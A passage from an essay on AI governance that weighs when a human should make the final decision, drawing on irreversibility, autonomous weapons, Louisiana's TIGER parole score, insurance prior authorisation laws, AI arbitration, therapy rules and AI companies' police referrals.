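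Applicants can't rely on the directive directly. Mabkhout (2026) explains in *Directive*, a legal dictionary entry, that such a directive is an internal rule. Officials who break it face administrative sanctions, but it gives outsiders no rights. If software refused an applicant in breach of the directive, the applicant would have to challenge the refusal itself.

### What a correction can restore

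Canada's scale treats permanence as a single quantity, but a death, a year in detention and a late payment are different kinds of loss. An agency that wrongly stops a pension can later pay the arrears with interest. The pensioner may already have lost a home, so even financial harm cannot always be fully reversed. A person wrongly detained for a year can be released and compensated but cannot get the year back. If a wrong decision causes a death, the person who died cannot benefit from a correction or compensation.

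Death also removes the person most likely to contest the decision. If an insurer wrongly refuses a patient life-saving treatment, the patient may die before winning an appeal. Appeals therefore protect people least when the harm is worst, so any human review of such cases has to happen before the decision takes effect. For a pension decision, later review may be enough if it comes quickly and the payments continue. Detention needs an early review and repeated ones after that, because the harm grows every day.

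Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, define irreversible decisions as those with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, legal, financial, strategic or political. This avoids a literal definition, which would cover every act because lost time cannot be recovered. Their examples include the use of force, shutting down critical infrastructure and binding adjudication. They would give AI systems no authority to carry out any such decision.

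Their definition is more usable than a strict one, and it rightly makes permanence a matter of degree. But the cost of reversing a decision can be a poor guide to how serious it is. Reopening a binding court ruling over a £40 parking charge might be slow and expensive, yet the ruling would hardly change anyone's life. Compensation, on the other hand, can understate the harm. If a government pays a standard sum for each day of wrongful detention, the detainee may have lost far more than that sum. Permanence is a strong reason for a human final say only when a decision is both grave and hard to repair.

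### Small steps to a permanent result

A rule about irreversible decisions can also miss harm that builds up. Shu and Wei give a formula for the chance that at least one of many actions contributes to an irreversible loss. If each of N independent actions has a probability p of doing so, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each action has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an irreversible loss, a single action looks safe. Over 10,000 actions, which an organisation running many AI agents could reach quickly, the chance of at least one loss is 63%. That figure holds only if errors are independent, which is doubtful when the same software takes every action. Its errors may occur together, which would make a loss less likely in any given period but larger when it happens.

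Asking a person to approve all 10,000 actions would not help much, since reviewers tend to miss more as the requests go on. It would be better to block only the few kinds of action that could cause the loss until a person approves them, so that the person sees ten requests instead of 10,000. If nobody can identify those kinds in advance, the organisation can limit how many actions an agent takes before someone examines their combined effect.

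Harm can also build up when every step goes as planned. Suppose software recommends extending a migrant's detention by 28 days, an official agrees, and this happens 12 times. The official could have ended any extension by releasing the person, and an assessor who looked at just one might have called its effects "likely reversible and short-term", which is level II. After 12 extensions, the detainee has lost 336 days. Foster care can work the same way. A child whose one-month placement keeps being renewed may know no other family after two years, so deciding whether to send the child home is harder for a judge than it was at the start.

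A rule can deal with this by counting the time that has already passed. For example, the software might process the first extension, but a person would have to decide any extension that took the total past 56 days. That person would have to justify the whole period, because considering only the next 28 days would repeat the software's mistake.

### When waiting is also permanent

In the amputation example, two days of delay did only 10 units of harm. If the infection were spreading so fast that delay did 50, the doctor should operate today, at an expected harm of 40, even though the operation is permanent. An approval step also causes delay, and the option-value argument supports it only while that delay does little harm.

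Requiring a doctor's approval can be fatal in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, if a hospital's AI system detects it at 3 a.m. and the antibiotics have to wait for a doctor who is busy with another emergency. A reviewer can also do permanent harm by rejecting a correct action. The reviewer who saved 1 per case by catching half the errors never did this. If she also blocks 1% of the correct actions, and each block causes a loss of 100 because a patient goes untreated, she loses 0.98 per case. Her net saving falls to 0.02, far below the 0.5 that the review costs.

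Irreversibility is more useful here for choosing what happens until a person decides. With both sepsis and life support, the system may act without a person only when its action leaves more choices open. Untreated sepsis can be fatal, while one unnecessary dose of antibiotics does little lasting harm to most patients, although some have serious allergies. The hospital could therefore let the system order the first dose for patients with no known allergy and have a doctor decide whether to continue the course. Life support should continue by default until a person decides to stop it.

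This approach fails when both options are hard to undo. A child left with a violent parent may die, and a child removed by mistake may suffer for years. In such cases, irreversibility cannot determine which option should be the default, and it is only a weak reason to have a person decide. A stronger reason is that the person may have information the software lacks, as the Allegheny call screeners did after hearing the caller.

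### Weapons that choose their targets

Using force can be both urgent and impossible to undo, which makes it the hardest case. Canada's directive does not settle this case because it covers the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces or national security systems.

A ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, so a rule that a person must approve every interception could sink the ship. Yet an automatic defence can also make fatal mistakes, as the Patriot system did in the Iraq war even though its operators could veto its proposals. Moor's argument for removing the override from driverless cars would apply here only if automatic defences almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile. Since neither approval nor a veto works well at this speed, human decisions are more useful earlier, when commanders can choose where the system may operate and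 what it may fire at, and turn it off when friendly aircraft are due.

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in January 2023, required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not require a person to approve each target, and it exempted some human-supervised defensive systems from an extra review by senior officials. The word "appropriate" lets the rule cover both a ship's defences and a planned air strike. It also makes the rule hard to enforce, because a commander who launches a weapon that finds its own targets can claim to have exercised judgement at launch.

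The argument from speed is weaker for planned attacks on people. A commander who holds back can often strike later, but nobody can undo the killing of the wrong person. Armed forces can reasonably object that an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator. A drone that turns back when it loses contact keeps a person in control, but gives the enemy an easy way to defeat it. Losing that drone may cost lives on the commander's own side, so here too either choice can have permanent results. The better argument for human control is that the person under attack has no chance to contest the decision, and that a faulty target-recognition program could repeat its mistake across every drone that carries it.

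The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and that restricts the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). These criteria consider more than whether the result can be undone. Shooting down a missile is as irreversible as shooting a person, but a correct interception kills nobody. A rule based on the target accounts for that difference, although it would still need limits for a missile defence that might hit an airliner.

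States have not agreed on any binding rule of this kind. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 states agreed to spend two more years developing a possible instrument. A group of government experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting formal negotiations.

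A large majority of states wants to go further. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate, according to the Red Cross. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Activists told CNA that forces in some conflicts have already used armed drones that can strike targets independently, though not on a wide scale.

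### Nuclear weapons

The major powers have found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons, at least in principle. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. Their statement was political, had no means of verification, and set no limits on the use of AI in early-warning systems or in advising leaders.

The case for a human final say is strongest for the decision to launch nuclear weapons. No sensible number can represent the harm in the reviewer calculation, and the decision is so rare that the burden of review hardly matters. Li cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that people should give disproportionate weight to catastrophic outcomes when consequences are irreversible. A leader whose country has missile submarines at sea can wait for confirmation and still retaliate after an attack,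 whereas launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war.

But a leader's control over the launch offers little protection if the warning is wrong and nobody checks it. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, after sunlight on high clouds set off its sensors. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had no power to launch anything, but he had to report warnings to his superiors. He reported this one as a false alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Another officer might have reported it as real. If an AI system combined the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, an officer would need access to the separate readings and time to compare them to have the same chance of catching the mistake.

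## Should a person decide when someone else's rights are at stake?

The people a nuclear launch would kill have never agreed to let a leader make that decision. People also haven't agreed to many ordinary decisions about their jobs, benefits or imprisonment, which may be a reason to have a human make them.

Suppose Maya lets an AI system choose the funds for her pension. Her permission justifies this because she can look at its record, set limits and switch it off, and she takes the risk herself. Now suppose her employer uses the same system to choose which staff to dismiss. The employer chose the system and keeps the savings, but the system's mistakes harm the staff. The employer therefore needs a justification beyond its own permission for letting the system decide who loses a job.

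Consent counts for little when people cannot realistically refuse. A job applicant who has to accept automated screening before she can apply agrees only because she needs work.

A lack of consent doesn't show that a person should decide, since defendants don't choose their judges and benefit claimants don't choose their examiners. Officials get their authority from the law, which can also require them to tell people about a decision, give reasons and hear a challenge. An agency could do all of this after software makes a decision. Anyone arguing for a human decision therefore has to identify something that notice, reasons and appeal can't provide.

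### A score that cancels the hearing

Calvin Alexander was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences in Louisiana when he prepared for a parole hearing in September 2024. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible, because a computerised score rated him a moderate risk of reoffending, ProPublica reported in 2025.

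The state corrections department and Louisiana State University researchers developed the score, called TIGER, to identify which prisoners needed counselling or training. From 2018 the parole board considered it alongside other evidence, and a low score could help a prisoner. LSU describes a man who left prison after 44 years, partly because his score was low. A 2024 law then made a low-risk score a condition of getting a parole hearing. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have moderate or high ratings, although some would be ineligible anyway. Experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to exclude prisoners automatically.

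Alexander received notice and some kind of reason. Appealing the score would have done him little good, because most of what it measures is in the past, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations. He admits that he once broke his parole by drinking and staying out after curfew. A reviewer could have checked the calculation and found it correct. Alexander needed someone who could consider what the score leaves out, including everything he had done in prison, and who could set the score aside, which is in effect the hearing he lost the chance to have.

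Alonzo Allen had such a hearing in 2021, with the same score and a similar record. A prison warden praised his efforts, a board member asked whether the score might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

One success doesn't prove that the board's judgment is better than the score. ProPublica also reports that 22.2% of people released on parole in Louisiana reoffended or otherwise returned to custody within five years, compared with 40.3% of those who served their full sentences. Good choices by the board would produce that gap, but so might the supervision that parolees receive.

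If 40 of every 100 prisoners with a given score reoffend, the score can't show which 40, so a ban also keeps the other 60 in prison. A defender of the law can reply that elected legislators may decide 40 is too many. They can also exclude whole categories of prisoner without an algorithm, and Louisiana has abolished parole for nearly everyone whose crime came after 1 August 2024. However, that rule isn't presented as an assessment of anyone. The state treats TIGER as a judgement about how dangerous Alexander is, yet it refuses to consider the best recent evidence about him.

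### Who may refuse treatment

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval, known as prior authorisation, before treating a patient. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent clinician must decide whether care is medically necessary after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

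The bill's sponsor, Josh Becker, argued that an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's history or needs, according to The Almanac's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* (2024). That reason gets weaker as the software improves. A more durable reason to have a person decide is that the treating doctor can then argue with someone who has the power to change the decision. The statute requires an insurer that refuses treatment to explain its clinical reasons, tell the patient how to complain, and give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

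Other states have copied the principle in weaker words. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) found that the laws passed in 2026 share the idea that an insurer can't rely on AI as the sole basis for denying care. An insurer can get around "sole" by adding a human signature, the same gap that European courts found in "solely". California's version is harder to evade because it lists what the clinician must consider, and Cigna's doctors, at 1.2 seconds a claim, could not have met it. It is hard to enforce, though, because regulators can't easily find out what a reviewer read. Maryland now requires insurers to report every quarter how many refusals they issued and whether they used AI, which would at least expose a sudden jump in refusals.

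Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a trial of AI-assisted prior authorisation in six states in January 2026. Six private companies review requests for services that the government considers prone to waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, set the terms in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025). A clinician must review every refusal, but the software can approve a request alone.

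That resembles California's protection, but the clinicians work for companies that profit from refusals. CMS pays each company a share of the money that Medicare saves. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the arrangement "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to these companies, because Medicare's regular contractors must follow their determinations. It also called doctors' participation "largely involuntary". Medicare's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from the campaigning newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. CMS partly offsets this incentive by cutting payments to companies with poor quality scores, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, according to Hanson (2026), *AI Companies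 Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

Researchers comparing these states with the rest of the country found that steroid injections fell by 15.0% in the first six months and the other listed services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). They could not tell whether patients had needed the missing treatments, so the drop could reflect less wasteful care, as CMS hopes, or the loss of necessary care, as its critics fear.

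Some patients waited instead of getting a refusal. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) published records that their digital rights group had sued to get. Hanson reports, based on these records, that the New Jersey company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter in February. Some had waited 23 days, though the company's agreement allowed three. The company blamed the rushed start and said it had fixed most of the causes. The records don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. Still, requiring a clinician to review refusals doesn't help a patient whose request nobody has answered, which is a good reason for California's ban to cover delay as well.

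### Software that may approve but not refuse

Under CMS's terms and several state laws, software may approve a request, but only a person may refuse one. Consent is part of the justification. If the software wrongly approves an injection, most of the cost falls on the programme that chose to use it. If it wrongly refuses one, the patient suffers, though she had no say in using it. An approved patient also gets her answer sooner and has little to complain about. Louisiana does the reverse with parole. A prisoner's score can rule out parole without anybody's agreement, while release requires a unanimous vote of the board.

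The rule has a flaw, because the software sorts the cases before the clinician sees them. Suppose it approves 800 of 1,000 requests and sends her the other 200. She knows that all 200 failed, which amounts to a recommendation to refuse them. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that critics of the Medicare trial make this point, and the experiments on automation bias support them. The company could mix in 50 unlabelled requests that the software would have approved. The clinician would then have to judge each file for herself, and a high refusal rate among those 50 would show that she was refusing too readily or that the software was approving too much.

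Requiring a person to review only refusals gives no real protection when one applicant's approval is another's loss. Suppose a city has 100 flats and 400 applicants. Software awards the flats, and an official then carefully reviews the 300 refusals. She finds 20 families with stronger claims than some of the winners, but no flats are left, so she would have to evict somebody or tell the 20 families to wait. The 100 approvals had already settled the 300 refusals. For flats, jobs or donor organs, a person who is meant to have the final say has to examine the ranking before anyone receives anything.

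Medicare can mostly avoid this problem because its costs fall on a large common fund, so approving one patient's injection doesn't take it from another patient. The same is true of most benefits. But in a lawsuit, an order to pay the claimant is always an order against the defendant, so a court can't use the asymmetric rule to decide which judgments software may issue.

### AI in courts and arbitration

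Official rules for courts tend to leave the whole judgment to a person. In China, the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) provide that AI may not replace judges however far the technology develops, that its output is for reference only, and that the judge remains responsible. Recital 61, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, similarly states that AI may support judges but that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity".

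These rules are clear about who signs the judgment but leave a lot of room for AI to influence it beforehand. *AI assistance to boost efficiency of judicial sector* (Cao, 2022) reports that the Chinese court planned to have a competent AI system supporting the judicial sector by 2025. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, police, prosecutors and courts across China use AI, but training is neither mandatory nor systematic. Judges without training may find it hard to tell when a suggested outcome is wrong. The European recital does more to address this by treating AI that helps judges interpret facts and law as high-risk, which places extra legal duties on its makers and users.

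Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties choose who will settle their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that rest on documents alone. The association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm that hosted a presentation by an association official. She stressed that the process is optional.

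Consent solves much of the problem in arbitration. Two building firms that want a quick answer about an unpaid invoice can accept a risk of error in exchange for speed. The American Arbitration Association projects that a typical small case will take 30 to 45 days with its AI arbitrator instead of 60 to 75, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*. A human arbitrator still revises the AI's draft if needed, authorises it and issues the award, according to AAA-ICDR, the joint name of the association and its international division. If the firms have agreed to use the AI, the human arbitrator isn't there to make up for missing consent, but to check for errors and answer for the award.

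Few firms have been eager to use the AI arbitrator. Quinn Emanuel's *What Is the AI Arbitrator?* (2026) reports that it had not issued an award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. Agreement given before a dispute begins is weaker than agreement given afterward. A small subcontractor, for example, may sign a standard contract with an AI clause on page 30 because the alternative is losing the work. The recital partly addresses this by also treating AI used in private dispute resolution as high-risk when the outcome has legal effects, whether or not the parties agreed.

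### Do people find an AI judge fair?

Courts rely on people accepting judgments that go against them, so it matters whether the public thinks an AI judge is fair. In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), ordinary people rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than proceedings before an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and a decision they could interpret, and in some circumstances people saw an AI court as no less fair than a human one.

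Chen and colleagues found that doubts about whether the AI judge would let people speak or understand their point of view contributed less to the gap than the belief that a human judge would be more accurate and thorough. If so, many people's preference for a human judge may fade as evidence accumulates that AI judges are accurate. This is a problem for the argument that citizens should judge one another as equals, since the participants don't seem to have been defending that ideal. But philosophers who hold that ideal can reply that the participants' views don't settle what people owe one another.

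Later studies found that people's views of algorithms in court depend on the type of case and the stage of the work. *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2023) found in two experiments with 1,822 participants that people expected algorithmic judges to be cheaper and faster but trusted human judges more. Trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases. *Algorithms in the court* (Barysė and Sarel, 2024) found that people thought it fairer to use algorithms for gathering information than at later stages. The Chinese and European rules would also put algorithms roughly at the information-gathering stage.

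All three studies asked people to imagine a court, so no participant risked losing a home or a child. The studies also predate the AI systems of 2026, which far more people have used. And a process can seem fair when it isn't. For example, a charming judge may make a litigant feel heard and still favour the other side.

### Before the decision or after it

Much of what people want from a judge seems to be a hearing and reasons, and an agency could offer both after software has decided. The UK has moved its general law in that direction. It had inherited the GDPR's prohibition on solely automated decisions, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most of them, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data. The organisation must tell people about the decision and offer much the same safeguards as the GDPR, including human intervention and a chance to contest the result. A decision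 counts as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement".

California has a clinician examine a case before it is refused, while the UK relies on the person affected to object afterward. Either can work better, depending on who objects. Suppose software refuses 10,000 applications, 500 of them wrongly. An official who reviews every refusal beforehand, using the same files the software used, catches a third of the errors, or about 167. If the office waits for appeals instead, 30% of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, along with 10% of the correctly refused. Applicants bring new evidence, so the official corrects 80% of the wrong refusals that reach her, or 120.

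| | Review before every refusal | Appeal after refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Files the official reads | 10,000 | 1,100 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 167 | 120 |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 333 | 380 |

Reviewing everything corrects more errors but takes nine times as much reading. If the office used some of the time it saved to help people appeal, and half of the wrongly refused applicants appealed, appeals would correct 200 errors and do better than prior review. For a decision about money that the office can later repay, this is a strong argument for the British approach. The drawback is that, as Huq pointed out, people with more money and education are more likely to appeal.

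An appeal also has to come in time. Under the Medicare trial, a doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician. But the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that she can formally appeal only after she has given the treatment and Medicare has refused to pay. If neither she nor the patient can risk having to pay the bill, the treatment never happens and there is nothing to appeal. A person should therefore examine such a refusal before it takes effect, as with other losses that can't be reversed later, and should be able to consider evidence that the software did not use.

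### Human discretion has its own bias

Giving the decision back to people also lets their prejudices and moods affect it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave a language model a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The judges' decisions depended on how sympathetic the defendant seemed, and precedent had little effect, whereas the model followed precedent regardless of sympathy. Some people would call the judges' response mercy, but a less sympathetic defendant with the same legal case could reasonably object that it was biased.

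Parole boards have the same problem. Prison Policy Initiative's *Parole in Perspective* found that some US states release more than three in four applicants and others barely one in four. Differences in law and in the prisoners may explain some of that gap. The differences within Louisiana's board are harder to justify, because the board assigns its members to cases at random. Two members voted for parole in about 21% of cases, and the chair did so at nearly twice that rate. Release now needs a unanimous vote, so being assigned one of the stricter members can decide a prisoner's case.

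TIGER would at least give two prisoners with the same record the same score. But it uses work history and criminal record, and the law professor Megan Stevenson told ProPublica that both reflect unequal job opportunities and heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods. Because the score is consistent, it repeats any such bias in every case. Researchers can measure this bias more easily than a board member's prejudice, but that is an advantage only if the state allows audits and changes the score when an audit finds a problem.

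Evidence of human bias is a good reason to constrain the people who decide. Louisiana could show the board the score as one piece of evidence, publish each member's voting record, and require written reasons from members who vote against release. Prisoners like Allen could still argue that the score was wrong about them. If tests showed that the board, like most of the bail judges, did no better than chance when it departed from the score, the state would have grounds to narrow the board's discretion. It would still need some way to consider evidence the score leaves out.

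Louisiana removed the board's discretion, but legislators and officials still choose when the score applies. In August 2025, according to ProPublica, the board considered prisoners whom the state wanted to release for deportation, and it did not have to follow the low-risk requirement. The board's director said this kind of parole was fundamentally different. People had decided that a moderate score could keep Alexander from a hearing but need not prevent another prisoner's release for deportation.

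## Does intimate information call for a human decision?

Calvin Alexander's risk score came from his criminal and work history, which the state already held. Other systems handle intimate information, meaning a person's health, sexuality, private messages and emotional state, which most people share only with someone they have chosen. It can seem obvious that software should not make decisions based on such information.

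That reaction combines worries about access, inference and use. Suppose Leila tells a chatbot late at night that she has started drinking again. An employee of the company might read her messages. Software might conclude from the messages and when she sends them that she is depressed, which she never said. An insurer might raise her premium, or the company might call her sister. Any of these can happen without the others.

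Intimate information is easiest to overlook when it is inferred, because the inference can start from data that nobody thinks of as private. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies infer sensitive attributes and signs of vulnerability from traces of ordinary behaviour, so people reveal more than they realise.

Having a person make the decision addresses only how intimate information is used. It usually worsens the problem of who sees that information, because the person has to read it before deciding.

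### Can a machine invade privacy?

Some people think that only a human reader can invade privacy. Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, argued this in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (Posner, 2005), where he defended the National Security Agency's surveillance of Americans inside the United States. He wrote that there is so much data that computers have to search it first for names, addresses and phone numbers. In his view, this search can't invade privacy because a computer is not sentient, and it even protects privacy by keeping most of the data from intelligence officers. Posner thought the only valid objection to officers reading the rest was the risk of blackmail or intimidation of political enemies, which he considered remote because the American government leaks so much.

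Daniel Solove, a privacy law professor, replied in a post now on TeachPrivacy. He wrote that Posner's reasoning would let the government put cameras in every home as long as only computers watched. In his view, Posner overlooked the power the government would gain, the chance that it would abuse that power, and the effect on what people dare to say. Solove also found the argument hard to reconcile with a 2004 ruling in which Posner held that reading a medical record invades the patient's privacy even if nobody could identify the patient.

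The ruling and the article are more consistent than Solove allows, because in both the harm comes from a person looking. But his other objections apply whether a person or software looks. If Leila knows that software scans her messages for signs of depression and that a flag could reach her family, she may stop writing about her drinking, even if no employee ever opens the conversation. The sifting also determines whom the officers investigate.

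In *Posner forgets himself* (Crooked Timber, 2005), Kieran Healy objected to how the surveillance had grown. He attributed the move from foreign to domestic spying to officials' tendency to watch everyone because they can, whereas Posner saw it as a sign of gaps in the country's defences. If Healy is right, a promise that only a machine will read the data offers little protection unless something also stops officials from finding new uses for it.

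Posner's argument is also weaker now that software can infer much more from what it reads. Searching for a phone number reveals almost nothing about the caller, but a current language model can read a year of messages and produce a plausible account of someone's marriage. An employer can act on that account whether or not the model is sentient.

A human reviewer can intrude on a user's privacy. Contractors who judge the accuracy of the output of the image editor in Microsoft's Copilot can see users' prompts, uploaded photos and the edited results, and some assignments contained sexual material, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'*. Someone who uploaded a private photo would probably prefer that a machine do this review.

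Some people may also disclose more to software than to a person. The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* mentions an Australian study finding that children may feel more comfortable reporting sexual abuse to a chatbot than to a responsible adult. This is thin evidence, and children who feel more comfortable may not report more. If the finding holds up, a rule that only people may receive such reports would keep some children from reporting abuse. But a child who tells a chatbot still needs an adult to step in.

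### Illinois's rule for therapists

Therapists routinely hear intimate information, and Illinois law distinguishes between assistance and authority in their use of AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, lets licensed therapists use AI for some tasks and forbids it for others.

| Task | Rule for AI |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing, insurance claims, general messages without therapeutic advice | Allowed |
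| Keeping records and therapy notes, finding outside resources or referrals | Allowed |
| Analysing anonymised data to track progress or find trends | Allowed if a licensed professional reviews it |
| Producing therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans | Only if the therapist reviews and approves them |
| Making independent therapeutic decisions | Forbidden |
| Communicating with clients therapeutically, including offering them empathy or reassurance | Forbidden |
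| Detecting emotions or mental states | Forbidden |

The therapist remains fully responsible for everything the AI produces. If anyone records or transcribes a session, the therapist can use AI for the notes or analysis only after telling the client in writing what the AI is for and getting written consent. The client can withdraw that consent, and accepting general terms of use that mention AI among other things doesn't count as giving it. Nobody may offer therapy to the public through AI alone, and each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000.

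The Act deals with each of Leila's worries separately. The rules on consent and confidentiality limit access, the ban on detecting emotions limits inference, and the ban on independent decisions limits use. The ban on detecting emotions is the strictest, since neither the client's consent nor the therapist's approval lifts it, and it may also be the hardest to apply. For example, software that writes up a session may note that the client felt hopeless. The software has recorded a statement if she said so, but it has detected a mental state if it drew that conclusion from her long silences. A therapist who reads the note a week later can't tell which happened.

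Illinois's approval rule is easier to evade than California's insurance law because Illinois doesn't define review, so a busy therapist could approve a plan after a glance. Like the asylum summaries, AI-written notes might leave out something important, such as a client's passing remark about pills.

The Act reserves treatment for human providers, but it doesn't require a human decision wherever intimate information is involved. Billing software can handle a diagnosis of bipolar disorder without any special consent under the Act. Religious counselling and peer support are exempt, although a pastor may hear the same confession as a psychologist. The Act's stated purpose is to protect clients from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. The National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) quotes another aim, protecting the jobs of the state's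 behavioural health providers, which has nothing to do with privacy.

The ban also stops an adult from choosing AI therapy, even if she understands the risks and would tell a program things she could never tell a therapist. Like Maya with her pension, she would be taking the risk herself. Illinois could reply that someone in distress is in a poor position to judge whether a treatment is working. That is a reasonable argument for testing AI therapy before anyone sells it, but it would be a weaker argument for banning a product that had passed the tests.

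### Who decides to break a confidence?

Therapists have a legal duty of confidentiality, but an AI company that learns a user may be suicidal or violent mostly makes its own rules about whom to tell.

OpenAI set out its procedure in April 2026 in *Our commitment to community safety*. Software screens conversations and accounts, and trained staff then review what it flags, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

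OpenAI has a different policy for users who may harm themselves. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that in 2025 OpenAI said it did not automatically refer these users to the police, out of respect for their privacy. If the user is a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parents instead. Since May 2026, adults have also been able to name one person whom OpenAI may contact, as *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains. When the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small trained team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason but no transcript.

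Under changes that OpenAI announced in October, ChatGPT will be able to act alone only to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence. This limit is sensible because the user can open another chat, whereas telling a mother that her son is suicidal can't be undone.

Human review before an alert can prevent false reports, but it exposes private conversations. Suppose software screens a million users, 100 of whom are dangerous. It flags 90 of those and 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 harmless people. If it alerted the police automatically, officers would get about 10,000 false reports. If staff read the flagged conversations first, they could dismiss most of the false alarms, but strangers would have read the private conversations of 10,000 harmless people. Most users would probably still prefer human review.

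Review also takes time. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that the non-profit Common Sense Media found the teen version often alerted parents late or not at all when teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The finding doesn't establish whether the software or the reviewers were at fault.

A person can also make the wrong decision. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged an account for conversations about gun violence. The company closed the account but did not tell the police, and in February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In lawsuits described in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), survivors allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended calling the police and that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI denies that public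 relations played any part, and says its investigators and lawyers report to its chief strategy officer. The province has also sued, alleging that leaders applied a "higher threshold" for reporting than the reviewers did, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the police.

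If the allegations are true, people decided at every stage after the flag, so a rule requiring a human decision would not have changed anything. The people who had read the conversations did not have the final say. Letting the investigators call the police on their own authority might have changed the outcome, but it would also have sent officers to more people who meant no harm.

Anthropic's referrals to police raise the same question about authority. In September 2026 a Florida woman told its chatbot, Claude, that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and the next night she mentioned a new gun. Software flagged the messages, human reviewers read them and the company told the police, who arrested her on a felony charge. She said she used Claude as a diary. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, the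 Florida law covers threats made in a way that another person may view. So the possibility of human review may be part of what makes a message to a chatbot a crime.

A month earlier, a user had told Claude on a Friday that he had bought a rifle and was targeting Anthropic's chief executive. The company called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and by early September officers had not arrested him. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) thinks the company was right to speak up in both cases, but objects that its policies don't explain who makes these decisions, how quickly, or by what threshold. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the four-day delay was a failure or a careful investigation. Companies could publish the threshold and the role of the person who applies it, and let an outside body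 check a sample of the cases they referred and the cases they dropped.

### Limits on access, inference and use

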